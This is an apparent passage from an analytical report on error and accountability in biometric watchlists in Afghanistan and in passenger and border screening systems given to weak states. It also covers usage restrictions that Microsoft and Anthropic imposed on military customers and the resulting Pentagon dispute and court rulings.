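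Biometrics helped soldiers, who often couldn't tell an insurgent from a farmer, and either might have no papers. Years after a bombing, a fingerprint on a bomb fragment could identify the person who built the bomb. Two Americans, Pendall and Sieg (2014), reported that arrests and warrants had risen in eastern Afghanistan, though this does not show that soldiers arrested the right people. A fingerprint is much better evidence than the travel patterns SKYNET used, but one found on a bomb's battery may belong to the shopkeeper who sold it.

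### How a record became a watchlist entry

A biometric record did not by itself put a person on the Biometrically Enabled Watchlist. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of DoD Support to Other Agencies' Requests for Screening* (2023) is the most detailed public account of that list. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center created the list in early 2006 so that soldiers would know whether to hold or release someone they had stopped.

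A military unit, another US agency such as the CIA or FBI, or certain foreign partners could nominate a person for the list. The center reviewed the nomination, assigned the person to one or more of 52 categories and tagged their biometrics in the central database. The next time someone scanned that person, the operator could see the category and a recommended action. More than 50 partner nations may also check people against the list.

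The minimum criteria for listing included suspicious activity, suspected intent and "circumstantial factors". Officials at the center told DoD OIG that US forces in Afghanistan used a lower threshold than usual "out of an abundance of caution". Elkan's rule predicts a lower threshold for commanders who lose almost nothing from a wrong entry. The list also included people accused of corruption or of stealing US property, and people who had failed a portable lie detector test.

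*Defense Biometrics* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that training for the officers leading these operations included no detailed instructions on how to use and manage the collection tools effectively.

### What happened after a match

In 2010 a Guardian reporter watched soldiers near Kandahar scan a goat herder's fingers and irises, according to an account republished by Common Dreams. The device gave a percentage as the chance that he was on the watchlist, and the figure rose with each scan. It never reached 100%, but the soldiers took him to the nearest outpost for interrogation. Like SKYNET's scores, the percentage presumably measured resemblance rather than the true chance that he was on the list.

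The thin public record contains no confirmed false match at a checkpoint. The closest case is a partial match, which leaves open whether the man was on the watchlist. The available figures show how often biometrics led to action, but not how often that action was a mistake. Between 2008 and 2017, biometrics and forensics helped the US military refuse 92,000 people access to bases and kill or capture 1,700, according to Defense One's *GAO Finds Pentagon Still Struggling with Biometrics* (2017). The military added 213,000 people to the watchlist in the same period. These totals cover every country where it operated, not just Afghanistan.

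For each person killed or captured, the military turned about 54 people away from a base. A driver or cleaner who lost a job this way may never have known that a watchlist was the reason. Even American border officials saw only one of three broad labels, such as "DoD Person of Interest", when a scan in their own system matched someone on the list. They had to ask the center for the evidence behind the label.

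More is known about matches during the evacuation of 2021. Many of the evacuees had worked for the US and were applying for a special visa. Counterintelligence agents interviewed Afghans who matched the list at bases such as Al Udeid in Qatar, and two US agencies then had to clear them before they could fly to the United States. Being on the list did not automatically stop anyone, and DoD OIG reports that many listed Afghans were not national security threats under US immigration law. This suggests that the list included many people who were not threats in the ordinary sense, though their entries were not necessarily mistakes. A man who stole fuel from a base, for example, might reasonably be kept off it.

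### How an entry came off the list

The center's procedure allowed removal on five grounds:

- biometrics confirmed that the person was dead
- new information had mitigated the original allegation
- the original allegation was erroneous
- the person was a citizen or permanent resident of the US, and the information did not meet the stricter rules for keeping files on them
- the person was an intelligence source.

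A removal request had to include a sourced explanation of why the original reasons for listing the person no longer applied, and the center sought agreement from whoever had nominated the person. Removal did not delete the person's record from the databases. The evaluation describes no way for a listed person to request a review. The center checks its information on Americans every 180 days, but the evaluation gives no interval for Afghans.

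The evaluation focused mainly on the opposite error, wrongly removing people from the list. It began after two senators passed on a whistleblower's allegations about the screening of evacuees. The inspectors examined 92 removals and found that in 20 cases, analysts had cited a rule meant for Americans. Analysts had also removed people for reasons the procedure did not include, for example because their offences were nonviolent. DoD OIG concluded that the center might have removed some people who should have stayed on the list. The center replied that it had rechecked about a quarter of the removals and found all of those justified.

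The figure of 20 out of 92 counts badly justified removals from the watchlist in a sample that was not random, so it can't be used to estimate how many entries were wrong to begin with. The best evidence on that is a brief remark in the evaluation that analysts removed some evacuees because the information against them was poorly sourced or not accurate enough. The evaluation doesn't give a number, and the Afghans whose entries were reviewed were those who had managed to leave. Someone who stayed behind with an equally weak entry may not discover it until they apply for a visa.

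DoD OIG recommended clearer criteria for removal, a new review of every evacuee's removal and the relisting of anyone whose removal was not properly justified. It also asked a senior Pentagon official to approve the guidance on nominating, validating, removing and sharing entries, which no oversight body had formally approved. None of its recommendations specifically asked the center to recheck Afghans still on the list, and senators had asked only about people the list had missed. Those misses were a reasonable concern, since the center had found at least 50 evacuees already in the US with potentially serious information against them who had not been on the list when officials enrolled them.

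### Iris scans and the estimate of 11,800 wrongful refusals

A better-known estimate of biometric errors among Afghans comes from an aid programme run by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. In 2002 UNHCR was giving Afghans returning from Pakistan a travel grant of $5 to $30 each, plus food and household goods. That autumn it began scanning returnees' irises in Peshawar to catch people who claimed twice, and it refused a claim if the person's iris was already in the database.

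Madianou (2019), in *The biometric assemblage*, notes that UNHCR turned away more than 396,000 people between March and October 2002 and that an error rate of 2–3% would have been common for iris recognition on that scale. The calculation is

0.03 × 396,000 = 11,880

which Madianou gives as "up to 11,800" people wrongly denied aid. At 2% the figure would be 7,920.

Staff made nearly all of the 396,000 refusals by interviewing people, looking at family photographs or recognising faces, rather than by iris scan. UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002) gives this total and reports 15 iris refusals in the first two days of scanning. It was published on 3 October, the same week that the scans began.

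The estimate also treats the error rate as the share of refusals that were wrong, but iris recognition error rates normally refer to a share of scans and may count misses instead of false matches. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, used the same 3% to calculate 60,000 false matches, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016). That is five times Madianou's figure and corresponds to 3% of two million people scanned.

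A year later, UNHCR reported in *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) that the system had checked about 202,000 people and refused about 1,000. Neither earlier figure fits these numbers.

| What the 3% applies to | Wrongful refusals | Does it fit the reported figures? |
|---|---|---|
| All 396,000 refusals in 2002 | 11,880 | No, staff made nearly all of these without scans |
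| All 202,000 people scanned by October 2003 | 6,060 | No, there were only about 1,000 refusals |
| The 1,000 refusals based on scans | 30 | Yes, but nobody measured this rate |

Even if all 1,000 refusals were mistakes, the false positive rate in the first year would have been only about 0.5%. Some refusals were certainly correct, since one woman admitted that her husband had forced her to go through the process eight times.

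As Madianou and Jacobsen correctly note, errors increase with the size of the database, just as they do with the length of a watchlist in Myanmar. Because each new returnee was also added to the database, the total number of false matches grew roughly with the square of the number of people. By 2021 the database held more than four million irises, about 20 times as many as in October 2003. If one of the first 1,000 refusals was a false match, the same software at the same threshold would have produced roughly 400 false matches by 2021, or about 4,000 if ten of those refusals were false matches.

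UNHCR stored the iris scans without names to protect refugees' privacy, so nobody can check the matches. PRIO's *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age*, an essay by Jacobsen and the former UNHCR manager Karl Steinacker, explains that a refugee whom the software confused with someone else could not prove that the stored iris belonged to another person. Staff could not overrule the match. When the scans began, one aid worker saw this finality as an advantage: "How can they argue now, the machine can't make a mistake."

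The refusals by staff may have included more errors. UNHCR called all 396,000 people "recyclers", or false claimants. But a year later it reported that it had turned away 73,000 families in 2002 and found that about 22,000 of them had already gone home and collected the aid. It gave no reason for refusing the other 51,000. By October 2002 it was also reporting savings of $8 million in travel grants, about $20 per refusal, which would include any grants wrongly refused.

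### What the Taliban could read

In August 2021 The Intercept reported, citing current and former American military personnel, that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices. A special operations veteran doubted that the Taliban had the equipment to use the data on them but said that Pakistan's intelligence service did. Two US military sources later told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person had worked for.

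Human Rights Watch published its findings in March 2022, after interviewing 12 Afghans who knew the country's biometric systems, six of them judges, as well as foreign researchers, UN staff and two US officers. Its evidence on what the Taliban could use varied from one system to another:

| System | Evidence of Taliban access by March 2022 |
|---|---|
| American handheld devices | The Taliban had some, and a former commander said they scanned him with one |
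| Biometric system for the Afghan army and police | Not known |
| Payroll for the army and police | One former official said yes; a former adviser said ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell |
| Payroll of the Supreme Court | The judges were convinced of it, but had no direct proof |
| Payroll of the intelligence agency | One former official said yes; unverified |

The army and police payroll also listed each person's relatives and two character witnesses, so anyone who could read it would learn about people who had never joined the security forces.

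The former commander said the Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. They told him they would kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military, but they found no match. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests someone may have prevented misuse of the data. Good software seldom misses an enrolled iris, though a technical failure is possible. In NIST tests, some programs missed fewer than 1.5% of people when searching 1.6 million records. If the commander was in the central database, the Taliban were most likely searching only the records on the device.

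Other, weaker evidence suggests that the Taliban did use government records to identify or find judges. Members of a Telegram group for judges said that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge in Bamiyan, whom officials arrested when he tried to renew his passport. Another judge said that Taliban members came looking for her at her mother's house. She believed that only the Supreme Court's system contained that address, but a neighbour or colleague could also have given it to them.

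The Taliban could find people without biometrics. One commander saw them checking faces and names at checkpoints against lists of former soldiers and police. Human Rights Watch documented 47 former members of the security forces whom the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared in the first two and a half months of Taliban rule, but it did not establish how the Taliban had found each of them.

### A risk that depended on the next government

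The Americans had planned to hand the biometrics program over to a friendly Afghan government. CENTCOM (2010) described a conference in Kabul at which American and Afghan officials discussed how the government could take "full control and ownership" of it. An interpreter who enrolled that year had no say in who would govern a decade later, and the record he used to enter an American base could identify him to the Taliban as a collaborator.

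Accuracy tests would not have revealed this danger, because it did not require a false match. The former commander said that a correct match would have meant death for him. If the Taliban had identified him, that would have counted as a wrongful listing in the sense used here, unless he was still fighting them.

The danger was foreseeable, since journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were using biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces on buses and execute them. Neither the US Army's 2011 guide to biometrics in Afghanistan nor an FBI account from the same year mentions securing the data on the ground, according to Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people’s lives*. As a precaution, a former deputy commander registered for his national identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges hid their profession.

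People whose biometric data had been collected in Afghanistan had no data protection law to rely on, and they could not replace an iris the way they would replace a stolen card. Human Rights Watch asked the US government, the European Union, the World Bank, the International Organization for Migration and three contractors how they had protected the data and whether they had warned the people in it. Only one company replied, and it did not want its answer published.

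The lack of names would make UNHCR's iris scans much less useful to the Taliban, but it also made a false match impossible to contest. A deployer could reduce both risks by keeping the names on a server abroad, where staff could correct errors and cut off access if the government fell. Something similar may have happened with the army and police payroll. The technology officers who lost access to it before Kabul fell believed the US had taken the servers out of the country.

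## Passenger and border screening supplied to weak states

Foreign governments and international agencies still supply weak states with systems for finding suspects, as the US did in Afghanistan, and many of these systems now screen travellers at airports and land borders. The best figures on how often such screening flags the wrong people come from the European Union, where staff must check every flag before police can act on it. The United Nations and the US offer similar tools to countries where that check may be missing or worthless.

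### From the booking to the flag

Governments can obtain two kinds of data about air passengers before they land. Advance passenger information (API) comes mostly from the passport and includes the traveller's name, date of birth and nationality. A passenger name record (PNR) is the airline's booking file, which can show the itinerary, travel companions, contact details, method of payment, luggage and travel agent. Passport data are fairly reliable, but passengers or travel agents enter the booking data, which nobody has to verify.

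In the EU, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit one to two days before departure. The unit's software checks the passenger against databases of wanted people and of objects such as stolen passports, and checks the booking against rules that describe how offenders tend to travel. The European Commission (2020) lists examples such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay, or a ticket bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card. A staff member then confirms or discards each match, and the unit passes the confirmed ones to the police or customs.

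These methods do catch people. In one of the Commission's cases, a rule based on earlier arrests led police to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. In another, a database match led to the arrest of a man wanted for kidnapping a 17-year-old.

### Five out of six

The Commission collected figures from EU governments for the first two years of the system. Scaled to a million passengers, they come to:

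| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Discarded after human review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags discarded | 84% | 81% |

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its ruling on the system, the Court of Justice of the European Union cited these figures and said that at least five out of six people whom the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be incorrect matches. That proportion is right for 2018 and very slightly too high for 2019. The Commission warns that governments did not count in a standard way, so a difference this small means little.

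The figure measures what the reviewers did, not exactly how often the software was wrong. One government told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it lacked the data to confirm them. Some of those passengers may have been the people being sought. The confirmed matches may also include people who were wrongly listed.

According to *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022), German reviewers discarded about 98% of matches in 2019, 93% in 2020 and 88% in 2021. Similar spellings, missing birth dates and conversion between alphabets caused many of the errors. By 2024 the share had fallen to 58%, calculated from figures in the German government's answer to questions from parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Some of that drop may be due to a change in counting,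 since the newer figures combine several matches for the same passenger and flight into one case.

The next such answer, the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), makes it possible to follow the flags almost to the end:

| Germany, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers screened (frequent flyers count each time) | 176,893,553 |
| Cases the software flagged | 247,042 |
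| Cases passed on after review | 100,406 |
| Alerts passed on that concerned objects, not people | 76,204 |
| Passengers whom officers met and identified as the listed person | 12,819 |
| Arrests | 1,556 |

Reviewers discarded 59% of the cases. If all the discarded cases concerned harmless people, the false positive rate was about 0.08%, or one passenger in 1,200. Even at this low rate, wrong flags outnumbered confirmed ones, and there was one arrest for every 159 cases.

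About 24,000 of the cases passed on concerned people rather than objects, and officers identified the listed person in roughly half of them. In some of the others, the passenger had booked a flight but never boarded. The government doesn't say how many involved the wrong person.

The risk rules accounted for only 4,615 of the flags, less than 2%, although officials had 83 rules running in October 2025. The answers do not include the number of those flags that were upheld on review. That number matters because a rule can flag someone no authority has ever suspected, and its error rate may be very different from that of a name match.

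### What the court required

The case began when a Belgian human rights group challenged the law that brought the system into force in Belgium. The court upheld the EU rules but interpreted them narrowly. It accepted that the many false positives made the system less suitable for fighting crime, and said that its suitability depended essentially on whether the human review worked properly. Its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), and the judgment set out the main safeguards:

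- Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for. Entries must rest on objective, non-discriminatory grounds.
- Governments may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel, not against ordinary crime or illegal immigration.
- Units must set their risk rules in advance. They may not use machine learning that can change the rules, or the weight of each rule, without human intervention or review.
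- The rules must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt and must not discriminate, even indirectly. Units must review them regularly to reduce false positives.
- A person must check every flag against clear criteria, and may pass it on only if there are grounds for reasonable suspicion. The unit must keep a record of the check.
- No authority may take a decision that significantly affects a passenger on the basis of the automatic flag alone.
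- Passengers must be able to understand how the rules work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The judge must be able to see the evidence and the rules behind a decision, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.
- After six months, governments may keep data only on passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

The limit on machine learning may not cover a model that developers train once and then freeze, because such a model does not change its own rules. But the court also argued that AI can make it impossible to find out why a program flagged someone, so the reviewer could not check the result and the passenger could not contest it. A frozen model can be just as opaque, so it is unclear whether a unit could lawfully use one.

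Critics doubt the safeguards are sufficient. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a legal study from the University of Groningen, argues that the court overlooked poor data and automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to trust the machine. The German figures suggest that reviewers there do not simply agree with the software, at least for name matches. Passengers also can't challenge a flag they don't know about. The judgment seems to imply that governments must notify people whose matches they confirm, but neither the EU directive nor most national laws expressly require this (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

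### The UN's goTravel software

In 2017 the UN Security Council decided that every member state must develop the ability to collect and analyse booking data. Many had no means to do so. The Netherlands had built the Travel Information Portal, which it donated to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism in 2018. The UN now offers the system to governments as goTravel, free for two years and then for a fee based on what they can afford.

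The most detailed criticism is in *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur*, published in October 2023 by Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor who was then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism. By then, only Norway and Botswana were fully using the goTravel software, but another 65 states were in negotiations, including Sudan, Mali, Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo. She was therefore mainly concerned about what would happen once such governments had the software, not about errors it had already made.

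GoTravel collects passenger data from airlines and sends it to a national unit like those in the EU. The unit can compare passengers with watchlists and apply its own risk rules. The UN does not write these rules, and governments need not report them. In 2023 the software did not support AI, but the UN expected future versions to support machine learning that would pick out previously unknown people by their behaviour. Depending on how a government used it, this could be the kind of system the EU court had ruled out in 2022. GoTravel also kept data for five years by default, masking names after six months, although the court had rejected keeping every passenger's data for that long.

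The UN says it considers human rights throughout the process. It looks at a government's record when selecting recipients, advises on legislation and training, and obtains assurances before handing over the goTravel software. It describes goTravel as compliant with human rights and privacy principles "by design" and says it follows the UN's due diligence policy. That policy forbids support where there are substantial grounds for believing the recipient may commit grave violations.

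Ní Aoláin was not convinced by the assessments. UN technical experts often carried them out by video call with officials of the state concerned, and she saw no sign that anyone checked the answers with local human rights groups. UN bodies had criticised several of the prospective recipients for torture or arbitrary detention, which supported her doubts.

Ní Aoláin's most serious objection is that, after the handover, the UN does not see how a government uses the data and cannot stop it from looking for journalists or opposition leaders. Recipients sign memoranda that may contain promises about human rights, but the UN admitted in its own evaluation of the programme that it could not enforce them. Ní Aoláin recommended pausing the roll-out, and the campaign group Privacy International has also called for the programme's suspension.

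The UN keeps no means of withdrawing goTravel, and the case for its involvement does not explain why. Defenders could reasonably argue that governments must acquire such a system anyway and that a commercial supplier might offer no advice on human rights. But Mali's government fell to a military coup while the country was a candidate for goTravel. If a government using the software fell in the same way, the next one would inherit the data already collected, as happened with the biometric records in Afghanistan.

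Ní Aoláin knew of no formal review of how accurately goTravel identifies people, or of the risk rules that governments might add. She cited a 0.1% success rate for screening in Germany and concluded that 99.9% of air travellers faced unnecessary extra checks at the border. This doesn't follow, because the software compares every passenger with the databases but flagged only about 0.14% of them in 2025. Her more general argument, that terrorists are too rare for a program to learn what they have in common, is much stronger, and the seven couriers in the SKYNET test illustrate it.

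### PISCES and MIDAS

At land borders there is usually no booking to analyse. Officers look up the person in front of them.

PISCES, short for Personal Identification Secure Comparison and Evaluation System, is a border screening system that the US State Department gives to some governments to help them intercept terrorists. It compares travellers' passport details, and in some versions their fingerprints or photographs, with a watchlist. Somalia launched it across its border posts in 2025.

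The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, developed a similar system called MIDAS (Migration Information and Data Analysis System) for countries that could not easily afford a commercial one. It records each entry and exit along with the traveller's biometrics, and can check people against national and international alert lists. Nigeria and Somalia have used it. Nigeria was also a prospective user of goTravel in 2023, so its officials could end up screening travellers with tools from two parts of the UN.

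PISCES and MIDAS look for people who are already on a list and are not designed to predict which strangers are dangerous. Face-comparison software usually relies on machine learning, but only to judge whether two pictures show the same person. Most errors from such systems are therefore likely to be false matches and wrongful listings. GoTravel could also produce the kind of wrong flags seen with SKYNET if a government used it to score people by their travel patterns.

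An EU unit has a day or more to check a flag while the passenger is still at home. At a land border, the flag appears when the traveller is already at the desk, often late in the day and with a queue behind them. If the officer has to telephone the capital, the traveller waits, perhaps overnight. Even a careful review there delays harmless travellers, while most people whose flags EU reviewers discard never learn they were flagged.

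### Six flagged travellers

Suppose that screening flags six travellers, and that the flags fail at about the rate the EU court described. The cases are invented:

| Traveller | Reason for the flag | What a working review finds |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Shares a wanted man's name; the booking has no birth date | Passport data give a different age |
| Student | An Arabic name spelled like a listed person's in Latin letters | The original spelling is different |
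| Nurse | Paid cash for a last-minute ticket | She is going to a funeral and has made the trip before |
| Cook | Took a long and expensive route | He stopped to visit his brother |
| Driver | Shares both name and recorded birth date with a suspect | His fingerprints do not match |
| Engineer | Listed as a suspect in a kidnapping | The match is correct |

If the unit reviews the six flags properly, it discards five and the police meet only the engineer. Without a working review, officers stop all six people. The student may miss a flight and the trader may pay a bribe. The driver is in the most danger because everything on the officer's screen identifies him as the suspect. He may spend days in a cell before anybody takes his fingerprints.

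Suppose the sixth traveller is a journalist whom the government listed for criticising it. The reviewer confirms the match, as the rules require, and passes the journalist to the police. In the EU, the reviewer should also ask whether there are grounds for reasonable suspicion, and the person can go to court. Ní Aoláin found that several prospective users of goTravel lacked courts independent enough to provide a remedy.

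An airport with a million passengers a year would get 5,900 flags at the EU's 2019 rate, or about 16 a day. Human review would reduce this to three a day. At 20 minutes per flag, the work would take one person 49 forty-hour weeks, so a poor country could probably afford the staff. Germany's unit has 100 staff, who would each handle about 11 cases a day if they did nothing else. The airport's real error rate could be higher or lower than the EU's, since the names, lists and data would be different.

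Giving the reviewer reliable data and a reason to use them would be harder. An official who clears a bomber may go to prison, while one who detains a harmless trader usually faces no consequences. Confirming doubtful matches is therefore safer for the official, and the country can still truthfully report that a human reviews every flag.

Wrong flags may also lead officers to miss real suspects. If five out of six people they stop turn out to be harmless, officers may start waving flagged travellers through, including the engineer.

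### Common names, missing birthdays and cash

People with common names are the most likely to be falsely matched. If a wanted man shares his name with 2,000 other men, a search by name alone would flag all 2,000. If their ages are spread evenly over 40 years, adding the full date of birth should remove nearly all of them, because there are about 14,600 possible dates and only about a 13% chance that at least one of the 2,000 has the same date of birth as the wanted man.

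This fails where many births go unregistered. Officials often enter 1 January when someone knows only the year of their birth, or has to guess it. If half of the 2,000 men have that date in their papers, and the wanted man does too, about 25 harmless men will match on both name and birth date, and they will keep matching at every border.

Names converted from one alphabet to another cause a similar problem. The same Somali or Arabic name can have half a dozen spellings in Latin letters, so the software has to accept near matches or it will miss wanted people. The setting for how close a match must be works like the threshold in a scoring system.

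Booking data create further problems for travellers who buy through an agent. The Commission reports that travel agencies and tour operators, which handle up to half of reservations in some EU countries, often give the airline little more than a name. Airlines' own records contain misspellings, titles attached to surnames and email addresses in the wrong field. If a machine can't read a passport, the traveller depends on an officer to type everything in correctly.

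Risk rules can also fail when officials copy them from one country to another, because behaviour that is unusual in one may be ordinary in the other. The Commission's examples of suspicious signs include paying in cash. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of traffickers pay for their tickets in cash. In a country where only 2% of other passengers do, a trafficker is 20 times as likely as another passenger to pay in cash, so the rule is useful. If 60% of other passengers pay in cash because few people have bank cards, the rule flags most passengers, and those it flags are less likely than average to be traffickers.

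The EU court's ban on indirect discrimination addresses part of this problem, because it covers rules that can single out an ethnic group without mentioning it, such as a rule about flights from a particular country. A government that receives only the software does not get the court's oversight with it.

### Who answers for a wrong flag?

If officers in Somalia wrongly detain a trader because of a match on a donated system, he might complain to the border agency, the software's owner or the donor that paid for the equipment. Each can give a partly reasonable answer. The agency can say that its officers acted on the match they saw on the screen. The software's owner can say that the program correctly reported a similar name and that an official decided to detain him. The donor can say that it paid for computers and training and has no authority over Somali police.

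Sometimes a fourth body, such as a foreign intelligence service, has put the wanted man on the list, and that body may be the only one that has the information to tell him apart from the trader.

Each of these bodies can correct a different part of the error. The agency can release the trader and record that he is not the suspect. The software's owner may be the only one who can change how loosely the program matches names. The listing body can add a photograph or remove a bad entry, and the donor can pay for reviewers and refuse to fund the next phase without them. If the agency releases him and nothing else changes, the system will flag him again on his next trip.

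The trader has little legal recourse against any of them. UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts, and American courts gave Zaidan no hearing even though a leaked document named him. The trader could in principle sue the border agency at home, but a Somali court is unlikely to obtain a foreign supplier's files.

Ní Aoláin argues that the UN could itself bear responsibility for abuses that its software makes possible. Holding a supplier responsible seems fairest where it had good reason to expect the abuse and provided the software anyway. The supplier's responsibility is less clear for an ordinary false match, which could happen under any government, but a supplier that knows such matches will occur can at least provide a way to correct them.

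Suppliers have the most influence before they hand over the equipment. They could require the receiving government to count its flags, record how many its reviewers discard and give travellers an office to complain to. EU governments already collect statistics on passenger screening. The share of flags discarded would be a useful warning, because a country that discards none either has an exceptionally accurate system or isn't really reviewing them.

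## The limits AI developers place on military and police customers

Where no court or legislature restrains a deployer, its contract with the developer may be the only outside limit on how it uses a system. A developer can refuse to sell to an army or police force, forbid certain uses in its terms, train a model to decline some requests, or cut off a customer that breaks the rules. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its services. In 2026 Anthropic held the Pentagon to two restrictions in its contract, and the US government responded by trying to bar the company from federal work.

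### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's commander had argued in print for a machine like Lavender. The Israeli technology site CTech reported that millions of calls had been recorded and that Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations, and said that its standard terms prohibited such use.

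Six weeks later, the company's president, Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions belonging to one unit, including cloud storage and AI services. The company would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Smith announced no change for the rest of the Israeli military.

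Microsoft reached this conclusion by examining its own financial records, internal documents and messages. It did not look at anything the unit had stored, because it does not open customers' files in such an investigation. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. That review addressed a somewhat different question, but its result suggests that Microsoft would not have discovered the surveillance by itself.

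Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted, 50 days after the article. According to the Guardian report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the article's publication in August, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. Unnamed Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data and suffered no damage, according to Lawfare. Officials have a reason to play down a loss, and replacing AI services takes some work, but the unit seems to have kept everything it had collected.

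Microsoft gave mass surveillance as its reason, not mistakes about individuals. It would have had to read the data to check whether the unit had wrongly identified anyone from the calls. Smith's statement included nothing for the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon already had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous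 warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025, while negotiating over a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into all of the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two.

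Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different arguments for restricting Claude's use in autonomous weapons and in surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) insisted that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular missions.

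The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also questioned whether the military could depend on Claude. He said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If he is right, this is the best evidence for the Pentagon's view, because a commander under attack may not have time to call. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in approving operations.

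Mistrust also grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

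Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction.

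### The designation and the two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic replied that the law let Hegseth restrict only the use of Claude in military contracts. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here".

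Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or maliciously alter a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California district court struck down the designation under that law. Lin found that the government had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything and had punished the company for publicly criticising the Pentagon. Under her order, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

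The second law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, which had earlier ended Bilal Abdul Kareem's lawsuit over the Kill List, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the company's good intentions did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

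Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deception and subversion in mind, not a company that openly enforces restrictions its customer dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Her reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a restriction written into a contract deceives nobody. The majority has a stronger point about new versions, because an army that builds its systems around a model needs to know that the next version will still do the work. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss changes that appear only in rare situations.

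The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. It also did not approve Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which Lin had found he had no power to impose.

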